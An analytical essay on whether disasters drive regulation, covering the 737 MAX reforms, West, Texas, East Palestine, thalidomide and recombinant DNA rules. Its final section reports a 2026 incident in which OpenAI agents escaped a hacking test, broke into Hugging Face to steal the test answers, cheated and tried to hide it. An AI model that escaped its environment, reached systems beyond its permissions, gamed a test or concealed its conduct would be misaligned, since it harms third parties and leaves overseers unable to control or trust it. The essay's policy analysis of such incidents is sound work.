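The two crashes were unusually similar. In each, a nearly new MAX crashed outside the United States within 13 minutes of take-off because of the same fault, killing everyone on board. The second killed fewer people, so the number of deaths cannot explain why only the second led to a grounding. More likely, a second crash so like the first made it hard to go on blaming one airline or one crew. Eight Americans also died in the Ethiopian crash, and some of the victims' families later lobbied Congress. Because everyone interpreted the second crash in light of the first, the two are not independent tests of how regulators respond, and nobody can know whether the Ethiopian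 crash would have grounded the MAX if it had come first.

### What the 2020 act changed

On 27 December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law as part of a large spending bill. The Act had support from both parties and authorised nearly $275 million over five years. The following table draws on a summary by the House Transportation Committee (2020).

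| Weakness | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| Pilots did not know about MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, airlines and pilots. This includes any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's input and could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure. Fines reach $1 million |
| Nobody had properly tested the assumptions about pilots | The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has validated those assumptions |
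| Companies could put pressure on delegated staff | The FAA approves each new member of a company's unit from 2022. Supervisors who harass or threaten members face fines, and members may speak freely to the FAA |
| Several alarms at once could confuse a crew | From 27 December 2022, the FAA may certify a new airliner design only if its alerting system separates urgent warnings from lesser messages and helps the crew decide what to do first |
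| Boeing did not redo its safety analysis after changing MCAS | A manufacturer must assess how each significant change to an existing design affects the whole aircraft, including how pilots would respond to failures |
| Boeing's managers missed or dismissed hazards | Manufacturers must run safety management systems, as offshore oil operators already did |
| The FAA's risk analysis did not ground the MAX | The FAA must review the method it uses after a crash |

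The act also deleted the instruction to "delegate fully", less than 27 months after Congress had adopted it. The FAA continued to delegate work, including to Boeing's unit, but it no longer had to hand over a function before looking for grounds to restrict it. For new and critical features, the manufacturer again bore more of the burden of proof.

This reversal is better evidence of an accident's influence than the reactor rules that followed Three Mile Island, because reactor rules were already tightening before 1979. Aircraft certification had been moving towards more delegation since at least 2005. The Transportation Department's inspector general had raised concerns for years about how the FAA oversaw delegated work, yet Congress voted by wide margins in 2018 to expand delegation. Without the crashes, it would probably not have restricted delegation two years later.

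Some of the act's requirements depended on further rules from the FAA, which issued the one on safety management systems in April 2024, more than three years after the act passed. Another provision, now in the US Code, addresses the four-second assumption. It bars the FAA from certifying an aircraft unless the manufacturer bases its design on realistic estimates of how quickly pilots respond, supported by test data or a similar technical method. But this prohibition applies only after the FAA has issued the necessary regulations.

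### The exemption of 2022

Boeing had two more versions of the MAX awaiting certification, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. Neither had an alerting system that met the new standard, because the 737's cockpit descends from a 1960s design that the FAA had repeatedly excused from newer requirements. By the autumn of 2022, the MAX 10 was clearly going to miss the December deadline, and the MAX 7 might miss it too.

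AviationPros' *Congress Clears FAA to Certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 Unchanged* describes the campaign that followed. Boeing's chief executive hinted that the company might cancel both models, and Boeing's unions warned of job losses. The pilots' union at American Airlines wanted the better alerting system, while the pilots' union at Southwest, the largest MAX customer, asked Congress to grant the exemption. Families of the victims opposed it, as did DeFazio and Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009.

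Congress put the exemption into a $1.7 trillion spending bill, which members had to accept or reject as a whole. It covers any design submitted for certification before 27 December 2020. The exemption had a serious safety argument in its favour, because many pilots would fly both old and new versions of the MAX and could make mistakes if the alarms differed. But the same argument would justify keeping a 1960s cockpit for as long as Boeing sold 737s. Two technical experts had proposed an upgrade that they considered acceptably safe, but it would probably have cost Boeing at least $1 billion and did not win support.

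Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, obtained a condition that every MAX must eventually have, at Boeing's expense, two improvements developed for the MAX 10. One is a calculated angle of attack, which the flight computer can compare with the readings of the two physical sensors. The other lets pilots silence a false stall warning of the kind that distracted both crews. Claims Journal (2022) quotes Cantwell's view that this was much stronger than the "no-strings-attached approach" others had first offered. But European and Canadian regulators had already said they would require the improvements, so the condition added little design work for Boeing.

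The deadlines were also generous. Congress set them to run from the date the FAA certified the MAX 10, which Boeing expected in late 2023 or early 2024. The FAA certified it only on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). New MAX aircraft must therefore have the improvements from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. Every delay to the MAX 10 also delayed the safety work on aircraft already carrying passengers. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) commits the agency to monitoring the work but cannot bring the dates forward.

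Despite the exemption, the 2020 act's alerting standard still applies to new designs. The FAA also required MCAS to use both sensors before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020, so a single sensor can no longer trigger the software. But the first time the alerting requirement threatened to cost Boeing a lot of money, Congress exempted the 737 MAX family, whose crashes had prompted the requirement.

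### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit, known as a door plug, blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air, though nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without four bolts. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, whereas in 2018 it had not grounded the MAX after a crash in the Java Sea killed 189 people. This time the accident happened over Oregon, there was no foreign crew to blame, and the FAA had a reputation to repair. Its faster response suggests that the earlier crashes had changed how the agency behaved as well as which rules it applied.

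The FAA then limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month, which probably mattered more to the company than any fine. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA later sought $3.1 million for alleged violations that included the door plug, a small fraction of the price of one airliner. Boeing had also asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 from a safety standard because a fault in its engine anti-ice system could overheat part of the engine's casing. It withdrew that request weeks after the accident.

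The door plug failure also exposed a limit of the earlier reforms. Most of the 2020 act concerns aircraft design, and this was a manufacturing failure. The FAA had already taken over one manufacturing check in 2019, when it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. FAA staff were therefore responsible for the Alaska Airlines aircraft's final certificate, but they did not notice the missing bolts. By then, an interior wall covered the panel. Ending delegation is not enough if the check comes too late, because an FAA inspector at the end of the production line may see no more than a company employee would.

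### What the FAA has handed back

The FAA has been loosening its restrictions on Boeing's factories since 2025. In May of that year it renewed Boeing's overall authority to carry out delegated work for another three years. In September it let the company issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft again, with FAA staff and Boeing taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In October it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). By May 2026 it was backing an increase to 47 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Boeing then struggled to keep up that pace because its wing production lagged (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*).

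On 20 July 2026, after a partial return, the FAA fully restored Boeing's right to issue certificates for its new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) based this decision on eight months in which it and Boeing had issued certificates in alternating weeks, with "comparable production quality findings" for both. This was a good way to test the change, because the same factory was building the same models throughout. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that its authority depended on them. The trial therefore cannot show how carefully Boeing will check its aircraft in five years, when it has more orders to fill and is under less pressure to demonstrate that it can be trusted.

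The FAA says the change frees its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they can find problems earlier. This argument is persuasive after the door plug failure, provided that the agency keeps the inspectors. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson that the aim was "not to soften our regulatory compliance requirements" but to make decisions more collaboratively. Before the crashes, Boeing and its supporters had also promised that delegation would free the FAA for more important work. The number of inspectors in the factories and what they find there will be a better test of the change than the FAA's assurances.

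Design approval has not loosened in the same way. Boeing had expected the FAA to certify the MAX 7 by 2023, but the agency did so only in August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software, alerting system and engine anti-ice system. The FAA says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on the MAX 7 in critical areas, including flight controls and how pilots respond to failures. The MAX 10 made nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, although the 2022 exemption meant it did not have to meet the alerting standard.

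Regulation of the MAX has therefore followed both patterns. Oversight of production behaved like a pendulum, which is partly what the FAA intended, since it had imposed the cap and withdrawn the certificates until Boeing improved. The law on design approval looks more like a ratchet. Before the crashes the trend was towards more delegation, so by Higgs's test even a law that stayed the same after 2020 would count as a ratchet. Congress has also continued to support parts of the law. In May 2024 it extended to 2028 the $3 million a year it had authorised for vetting delegated staff (US Code).

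Six years is a short time to judge whether the tighter rules will last, given that American reactor rules went more than forty years before their general overhaul. The 2022 exemption also sets a precedent for any other manufacturer with a delayed aircraft and a large workforce. Boeing's delegated authority comes up for renewal in mid-2028, a few months before the authorised funding for vetting its staff runs out.

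## Disasters that changed little, and strict rules adopted without one at home

Three Mile Island, Piper Alpha, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX crashes all led to tighter rules, so these cases alone cannot show whether disasters always lead to stricter rules or whether stricter rules require a disaster. A 2013 explosion in Texas and a 2023 derailment in Ohio alarmed the public but changed little. The American drug law of 1962 and the first rules on genetic engineering in the 1970s were adopted without a disaster at home.

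### West, Texas: a rule that changed with the president

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser company in the town of West, Texas. About twenty minutes later, it set off 20 to 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode in a fire. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and 3 members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The Board is a federal body that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue rules. DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016) puts the damage at about $230 million.

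The Board found that the firefighters had not known the fertiliser could explode. It also found that the same danger existed outside West. The Synergist (2016) reports that 83% of the facilities that store this grade of ammonium nitrate are within a quarter of a mile of a home.

Federal rules did not adequately cover ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program, which requires sites holding large amounts of certain listed chemicals to assess their hazards and plan for accidents. The company in West was covered because it stored ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had storage rules for ammonium nitrate, but the Board concluded that following them would not have been enough to prevent such a disaster, as DTN reports.

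In August 2013 President Barack Obama ordered the agencies to improve chemical safety. The EPA responded with a rule published on 13 January 2017, almost four years after the explosion and a week before Obama left office. It required companies to investigate the root causes of accidents, hire outside auditors after an accident and hold exercises with local emergency services. Some industries also had to study whether they could switch to safer technology. But the EPA did not add ammonium nitrate to its list, although the Board had asked it to, so the new requirements would not have covered the substance that exploded.

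The rule has been in dispute ever since. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) and an entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda give the reasons for each version.

| Date | What prompted it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Obama's order after the explosion | Added the new requirements |
| December 2019 | Three petitions to reconsider the 2017 rule | Removed most of the new accident-prevention requirements |
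| March 2024 | President Biden's order on climate change and environmental justice | Restored many of them and added others |
| February 2026 (proposal) | President Trump's orders cancelling Biden's and promoting domestic energy | Would remove or weaken many of the 2024 requirements |

Only the first version of the rule was a response to West. By 2024 even the officials who wanted a strict rule justified it mainly on other grounds, and what happened to it depended on who was president.

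In May 2016 federal investigators announced that someone had started the fire deliberately, and critics of the EPA's plan argued that a rule about accidents could not have stopped an arsonist. Others have disputed the investigators' finding. Even if it is right, the critics' argument is weak, because the company kept the fertiliser in wooden bins inside a wooden building, where a fire from any cause could reach it.

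The EPA expects the 2026 proposal to save operators about $235 million to $240 million a year. Roughly 70% of that would come from dropping the requirement to adopt safer technologies. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) notes that existing facilities would not even have to study them. The agency mainly argues that it lacks specific data showing that the requirements reduce accidents, but such data could hardly exist yet. The EPA's own history of the rule says that most of the 2017 version never went into effect, and companies have until May 2027 to meet most of the main requirements of the 2024 version. Comments closed in April. A law firm's note, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), still described the rule as a proposal in August, and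 no final rule seems to have followed by early December.

The West case lacked a finished proposal that fitted the accident. The agencies had the legal power to act and a president who wanted them to, but they started writing a rule after the explosion and took so long that a new administration could stop it before companies had to comply. The well control rule that followed Deepwater Horizon took even longer, but it survived a change of president largely intact, partly because drillers had already bought much of the equipment. Chemical companies had spent little on complying with the 2017 rule when the EPA withdrew most of it.

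OSHA tried to move faster in 2015 by reinterpreting an exemption for retailers so that fertiliser dealers would come under its stricter standard for hazardous chemicals. A federal appeals court struck this down the next year because OSHA had skipped the public notice and comment procedure, the same mistake that had undone the first drilling safety notice in 2010. Texas passed a law in 2015 on storing ammonium nitrate and inspecting the sites, but the Board called the legislature's efforts "not entirely adequate", according to the Texas Tribune (2016).

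### East Palestine: a finished bill without the votes

Nobody died when a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* attributes the derailment to a wheel bearing that overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, eleven of them carrying hazardous materials. Three days later, officials who feared an explosion had crews release and burn the toxic chemical in five tank cars, and pictures of the black cloud over the town spread worldwide.

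Within a month of the derailment, on 1 March, Ohio's two senators, the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican J. D. Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act. It addressed the cause of the derailment by requiring more of the trackside detectors that measure the temperature of passing bearings. The last two detectors the train passed were about 20 miles apart, and by the time the second raised an alarm, the crew could not stop safely. According to the Office of Rep. Chris Deluzio's *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill*, the current version would require a detector every 15 miles on average, compared with every 25 miles now. It would also apply stricter standards to more hazardous materials, raise fines and require at least two crew members on a train.

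The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 10 May 2023, just over three months after the derailment, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act*. But neither that bill nor a second version reached a full Senate vote, Trains reported in *Senators introduce new version of Railway Safety Act* (2026).

The main obstacle was again the Senate's 60-vote threshold, since only two Republicans on the committee had supported the bill. The railways opposed parts of it, above all the two-person minimum for crews. They reasonably pointed out that the train at East Palestine already had three people on board. Rail unions had wanted the minimum for years and used the derailment to promote it, as policy entrepreneurs do. They argue that a second person matters once something has gone wrong, whatever the cause. But including the requirement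 let opponents argue that much of the bill had little to do with East Palestine.

The railways had also promised in March 2023 to install about 1,000 more detectors voluntarily, which made a legal requirement look less urgent, one of the reasons Kingdon gives for a policy window closing. The federal rail regulator did issue a rule in April 2024 requiring two-person crews on most trains, but it had proposed that rule in July 2022, six months before the derailment.

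A third version of the bill came in February 2026. In May, President Trump publicly supported it, according to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union. That month, a House committee also voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transportation bill. Attaching a contested measure to a bill that Congress has to pass is a good tactic, and the aircraft-safety act of 2020 became law that way. This time the larger bill stalled too, mostly over how to pay for roads.

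In July the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked senators to attach the rail measure to a temporary extension of the existing transportation law if the larger bill was not ready. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees involved, was leaning against this. Wilson (2026) reported in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* that Congress extended the law only until 11 December. By early November the full House had neither debated nor voted on the larger bill, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought the House was unlikely to do so before the new Congress meets in January.

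East Palestine had almost everything that West lacked. The bill was finished early, much of it fitted the accident, and its supporters came to include a president and a vice-president who had helped to write it. Yet after more than three and a half years there is still no law. The bill may yet pass, because the Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is preparing to lead the Commerce Committee again, calls it "absolutely" a priority (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats*). If it passes in 2027, people will probably remember East Palestine as another disaster that led to a law, although a change in the Senate's membership will have mattered at least as much.

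### Thalidomide: a disaster mostly in other countries

The sedative thalidomide caused severe malformations worldwide in more than 10,000 children whose mothers took it while pregnant. Very few were American, yet the United States responded with one of the strictest drug laws of its time.

Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. His 1961 bill would have required companies to license their patents to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs worked. Companies and their allies in the Senate resisted, and by June 1962 the Judiciary Committee had removed or weakened most of the bill.

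Meanwhile, Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had been holding up the application to sell thalidomide. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* recounts that it was one of the first she reviewed after joining the agency in 1960, and that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. She was specifically worried about nerve damage in adults. Doctors abroad connected the drug to birth defects in late 1961, and the company then withdrew its application.

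The public heard about this on 15 July 1962, when the Washington Post published Kelsey's story on its front page. Kefauver's staff had brought it to the paper. Congress then revived and strengthened the bill, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the article.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug was effective, as well as showing that it was safe, which they already had to do (FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*). The FDA now had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, so a company could no longer start selling one just because a deadline had passed. These changes put more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The law also gave the FDA control over drug trials and required researchers, with some exceptions, to obtain patients' consent.

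The rules on trials addressed a real failure in the United States, where about 20,000 patients had taken thalidomide in an unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The requirement for effectiveness is harder to connect to the disaster, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative and the older requirement for safety had kept it off the American market. Senator Kefauver already wanted proof of effectiveness, and the disaster created enough political support to pass that requirement, but not the patent provisions he had started with.

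The number of victims does not explain which country acted first. West Germany, where thalidomide was invented, had thousands of affected children but did not adopt a comprehensive system for approving drugs until 1976. Britain passed its main drug law in 1968. The United States acted first, and it already had a drafted bill, a senator who had spent two years on it, and an agency that reviewed new drugs.

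For Americans, thalidomide was more or less a near miss. Near misses often change nothing, like the stuck valve at the Davis-Besse reactor in 1977, which the public never heard about. But Americans could see from Europe what would have happened if Kelsey had given in. The bill therefore didn't need a disaster at home to pass, though it probably needed one somewhere, given how badly it was doing in June. A disaster also prompted the older safety requirement, which Congress adopted in 1938, the year after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans.

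### Recombinant DNA: rules before any accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They could put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which would copy it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

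In July 1974 a group led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have used DNA from animal viruses. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to write guidelines. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the moratorium almost everywhere, although nobody could have enforced it.

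About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that any that escaped would do little harm. The participants wanted to keep the ban on the most dangerous experiments.

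In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into binding conditions for its grants, although no accident with recombinant DNA had harmed anyone. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, assigned each type of experiment to a combination of them, and banned a few types. They were stricter than the recommendations on several points.

NIH started to relax the guidelines within three years. In 1977 infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily be turned into one that would cause an epidemic. NIH also ran the kind of experiment people had feared, putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, and by the early 1980s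 most of the work needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

This loosening differs from the tightening and relaxing of rules after an industrial accident, because NIH had set strict rules when it knew little and relaxed them as it learned more. The historian Susan Wright disagreed in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that the evidence covered only part of the field and that pressure from scientists and the new biotechnology industry was a major reason for the change. The pressure was real, since American researchers feared falling behind foreign ones. But experience since then has mostly supported the decision, because nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of routine gene transfer. For the same reason, we cannot show that the original rules prevented any harm.

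Several conditions made early action possible. The people who understood the danger were also the ones doing the experiments, so nobody had to overcome their opposition. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and most depended on public money, so NIH could impose its guidelines without a new law from Congress. Researchers could copy containment methods from laboratories that already handled dangerous microbes. Almost no industry existed to object. Genentech, the first major company founded to use the technique, started in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out.

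The scientists also moved first because they feared that politicians would otherwise write the rules. The fear was realistic. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. Members of Congress then introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have extended the rules to private companies. Scientists lobbied against the strictest of them, and none passed. Companies outside the grant system mostly followed the guidelines by choice.

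Recombinant DNA had caused no disaster, but the scientists at Asilomar knew of accidents in closely related work. The monkey virus that Berg wanted to use had contaminated polio vaccines given to millions of people between 1955 and 1963, and workers in ordinary microbiology laboratories had died of infections they caught there.

### Whether regulation needs a disaster

The disasters in West, Texas, and East Palestine, Ohio, have not produced lasting new rules, and the DNA guidelines were adopted without a disaster. These cases contradict the literal claim that a disaster is both necessary and sufficient for strict regulation. But people who say that regulation needs a disaster usually mean that strict rules are much more likely after one, and a few exceptions cannot refute that.

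We should expect to find cases like these four even if disasters make strict laws much more likely. Suppose a disaster raises the chance of a strict new law within three years from 5% to 25%. Three out of four disasters would still not lead to one. Suppose also that an industry has a disaster in 10 out of 100 three-year periods. On average, 2.5 strict laws would pass in those 10 periods and 4.5 in the other 90, so most strict laws would pass without a disaster.

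The four cases better fit the narrower claim that passing a strict statute against organised opposition takes a disaster somewhere. Kefauver's bill was failing until Americans heard about thalidomide. Congress passed none of the DNA bills that scientists opposed, and the rules adopted without an accident came from a funder that could act alone. Similarly, the tightening of American reactor rules in the decade before Three Mile Island came largely from regulators who already had the power to do it. Four cases are too few to establish even this claim, and the AI laws that several governments have passed before any AI disaster are evidence against it.

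## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach, July 2026: the political response to an AI incident without deaths

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were trying to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, and nobody was hurt.

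Researchers had warned of such an incident for years. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts thought governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The Three Mile Island accident also killed nobody, but the nuclear regulator issued binding orders within the year. Nearly five months after the breach, Washington had produced several bills and a set of voluntary promises.

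### The rules before July

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most capable models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission's power to fine developers under these rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Legislators had set that date in 2024, so this power does not count as a response to the breach.

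California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law fits the breach poorly, because losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Another category, covering models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, might apply, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

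The federal government had no comparable law. President Donald Trump's administration had rescinded a 2023 order that made companies share safety test results, and it wanted to leave the industry largely alone. Kahn and Forlini say this approach changed in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed national security officials and financial regulators.

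In early June, Trump ordered federal agencies to protect their networks against AI-powered attacks and to set up a classified process for evaluating what the most capable ("frontier") AI models could do in a cyberattack. The order invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but ruled out any mandatory licence.

Later that week the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls about two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

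No federal response to the breach has gone as far as those export controls, imposed a month before it. In that earlier case, a laboratory finding about a model's safeguards was enough to take the model off the market for two weeks, because the Commerce Department already had the legal power to act.

### From the disclosures to the December deadlines

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own. The following table lists the main American steps from June to early December.

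| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force and latest status |
|---|---|---|
| June | Executive order on AI and cybersecurity | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for companies |
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Binding, but lifted after about two weeks |
| June | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Proposed; developed into the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; still in a House committee in late November |
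| About the same time | FRONTIER Act | Proposed; its co-sponsor outlined changes in November, without new text |
| 10 September | Two senators demand information from OpenAI | Inquiries, which create no rule |
| 29 September | Lawsuit against OpenAI in California | Would bind OpenAI if it succeeds |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | Creates no rule |
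| October | White House task force tells companies to report and fix rogue behaviour | Legal force unclear |
| 3 December | Deadlines for auditors and internal controls | Voluntary |

Congress took up the breach in earnest only in September. The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules. OpenAI told the senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

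Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the lawsuit, accusing OpenAI of breaking California's law on unauthorised computer access. The group is asking for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. They had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

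### A kill switch that might not have applied

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict a system or shut it down. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

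Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They cited the breach in their announcement and said that "the danger of advanced frontier AI models is no longer theoretical," according to CFO Dive. But the draft on Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before anyone outside the two companies is likely to have known about the breach. Lieu and Moran were acting as policy entrepreneurs, using the breach to promote a bill they had already drafted.

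The bill does not fit the problem very well. It counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out of that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase.

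The revenue threshold is another difficulty. The bill covers a company if it offers a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, and it made the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, widely available only on 9 July. If the threshold applies to each model separately, neither would have met it. The department could read the definition more broadly, or revise it in the yearly update the bill requires.

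Even if the bill had covered the breach, a shutdown switch would have helped only if someone had known to use it. Hugging Face's staff and software detected the intrusion and stopped it on the company's own systems. OpenAI could presumably have turned its models off, but the agents tried to hide their cheating, which suggests that noticing what they were doing was harder than shutting them down.

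Another objection is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the shutdown power, which Stan (2026) calls "the catch" in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. The bill requires orders to be proportionate and lets companies challenge them in a federal appeals court. But asking the department to reconsider would not suspend an order, and the request would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days.

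### The accord and its deadlines

Trump chose self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

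The signatories and their allies disagreed about what they had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but a voluntary pact does not provide any.

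The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. As Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

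According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which closely matches what went wrong in the breach. A competent auditor with access to test environments might well catch a weakness like the one in July, so the commitment could be useful even without a law.

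The obvious precedent is INPO, the nuclear industry's self-policing body. It is only partly encouraging, because INPO's influence depended partly on the federal regulator's power to close plants. No regulator has a general power to halt AI companies' work, though the companies learned in June that the government can sometimes find a legal way to take a model off the market.

### Was the breach a focusing event?

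The breach meets Birkland's first criterion, suddenness, since the intruder moved through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. It is less certain that the breach was rare. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", but by late September Basu was describing the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public. As long as companies decide which incidents to report, outsiders cannot know how rare they are.

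The breach did little actual harm, so it qualifies mainly because it showed that greater harm was possible later. Whether such an event qualifies depends more on interpretation than it does for a fire that killed 167 people.

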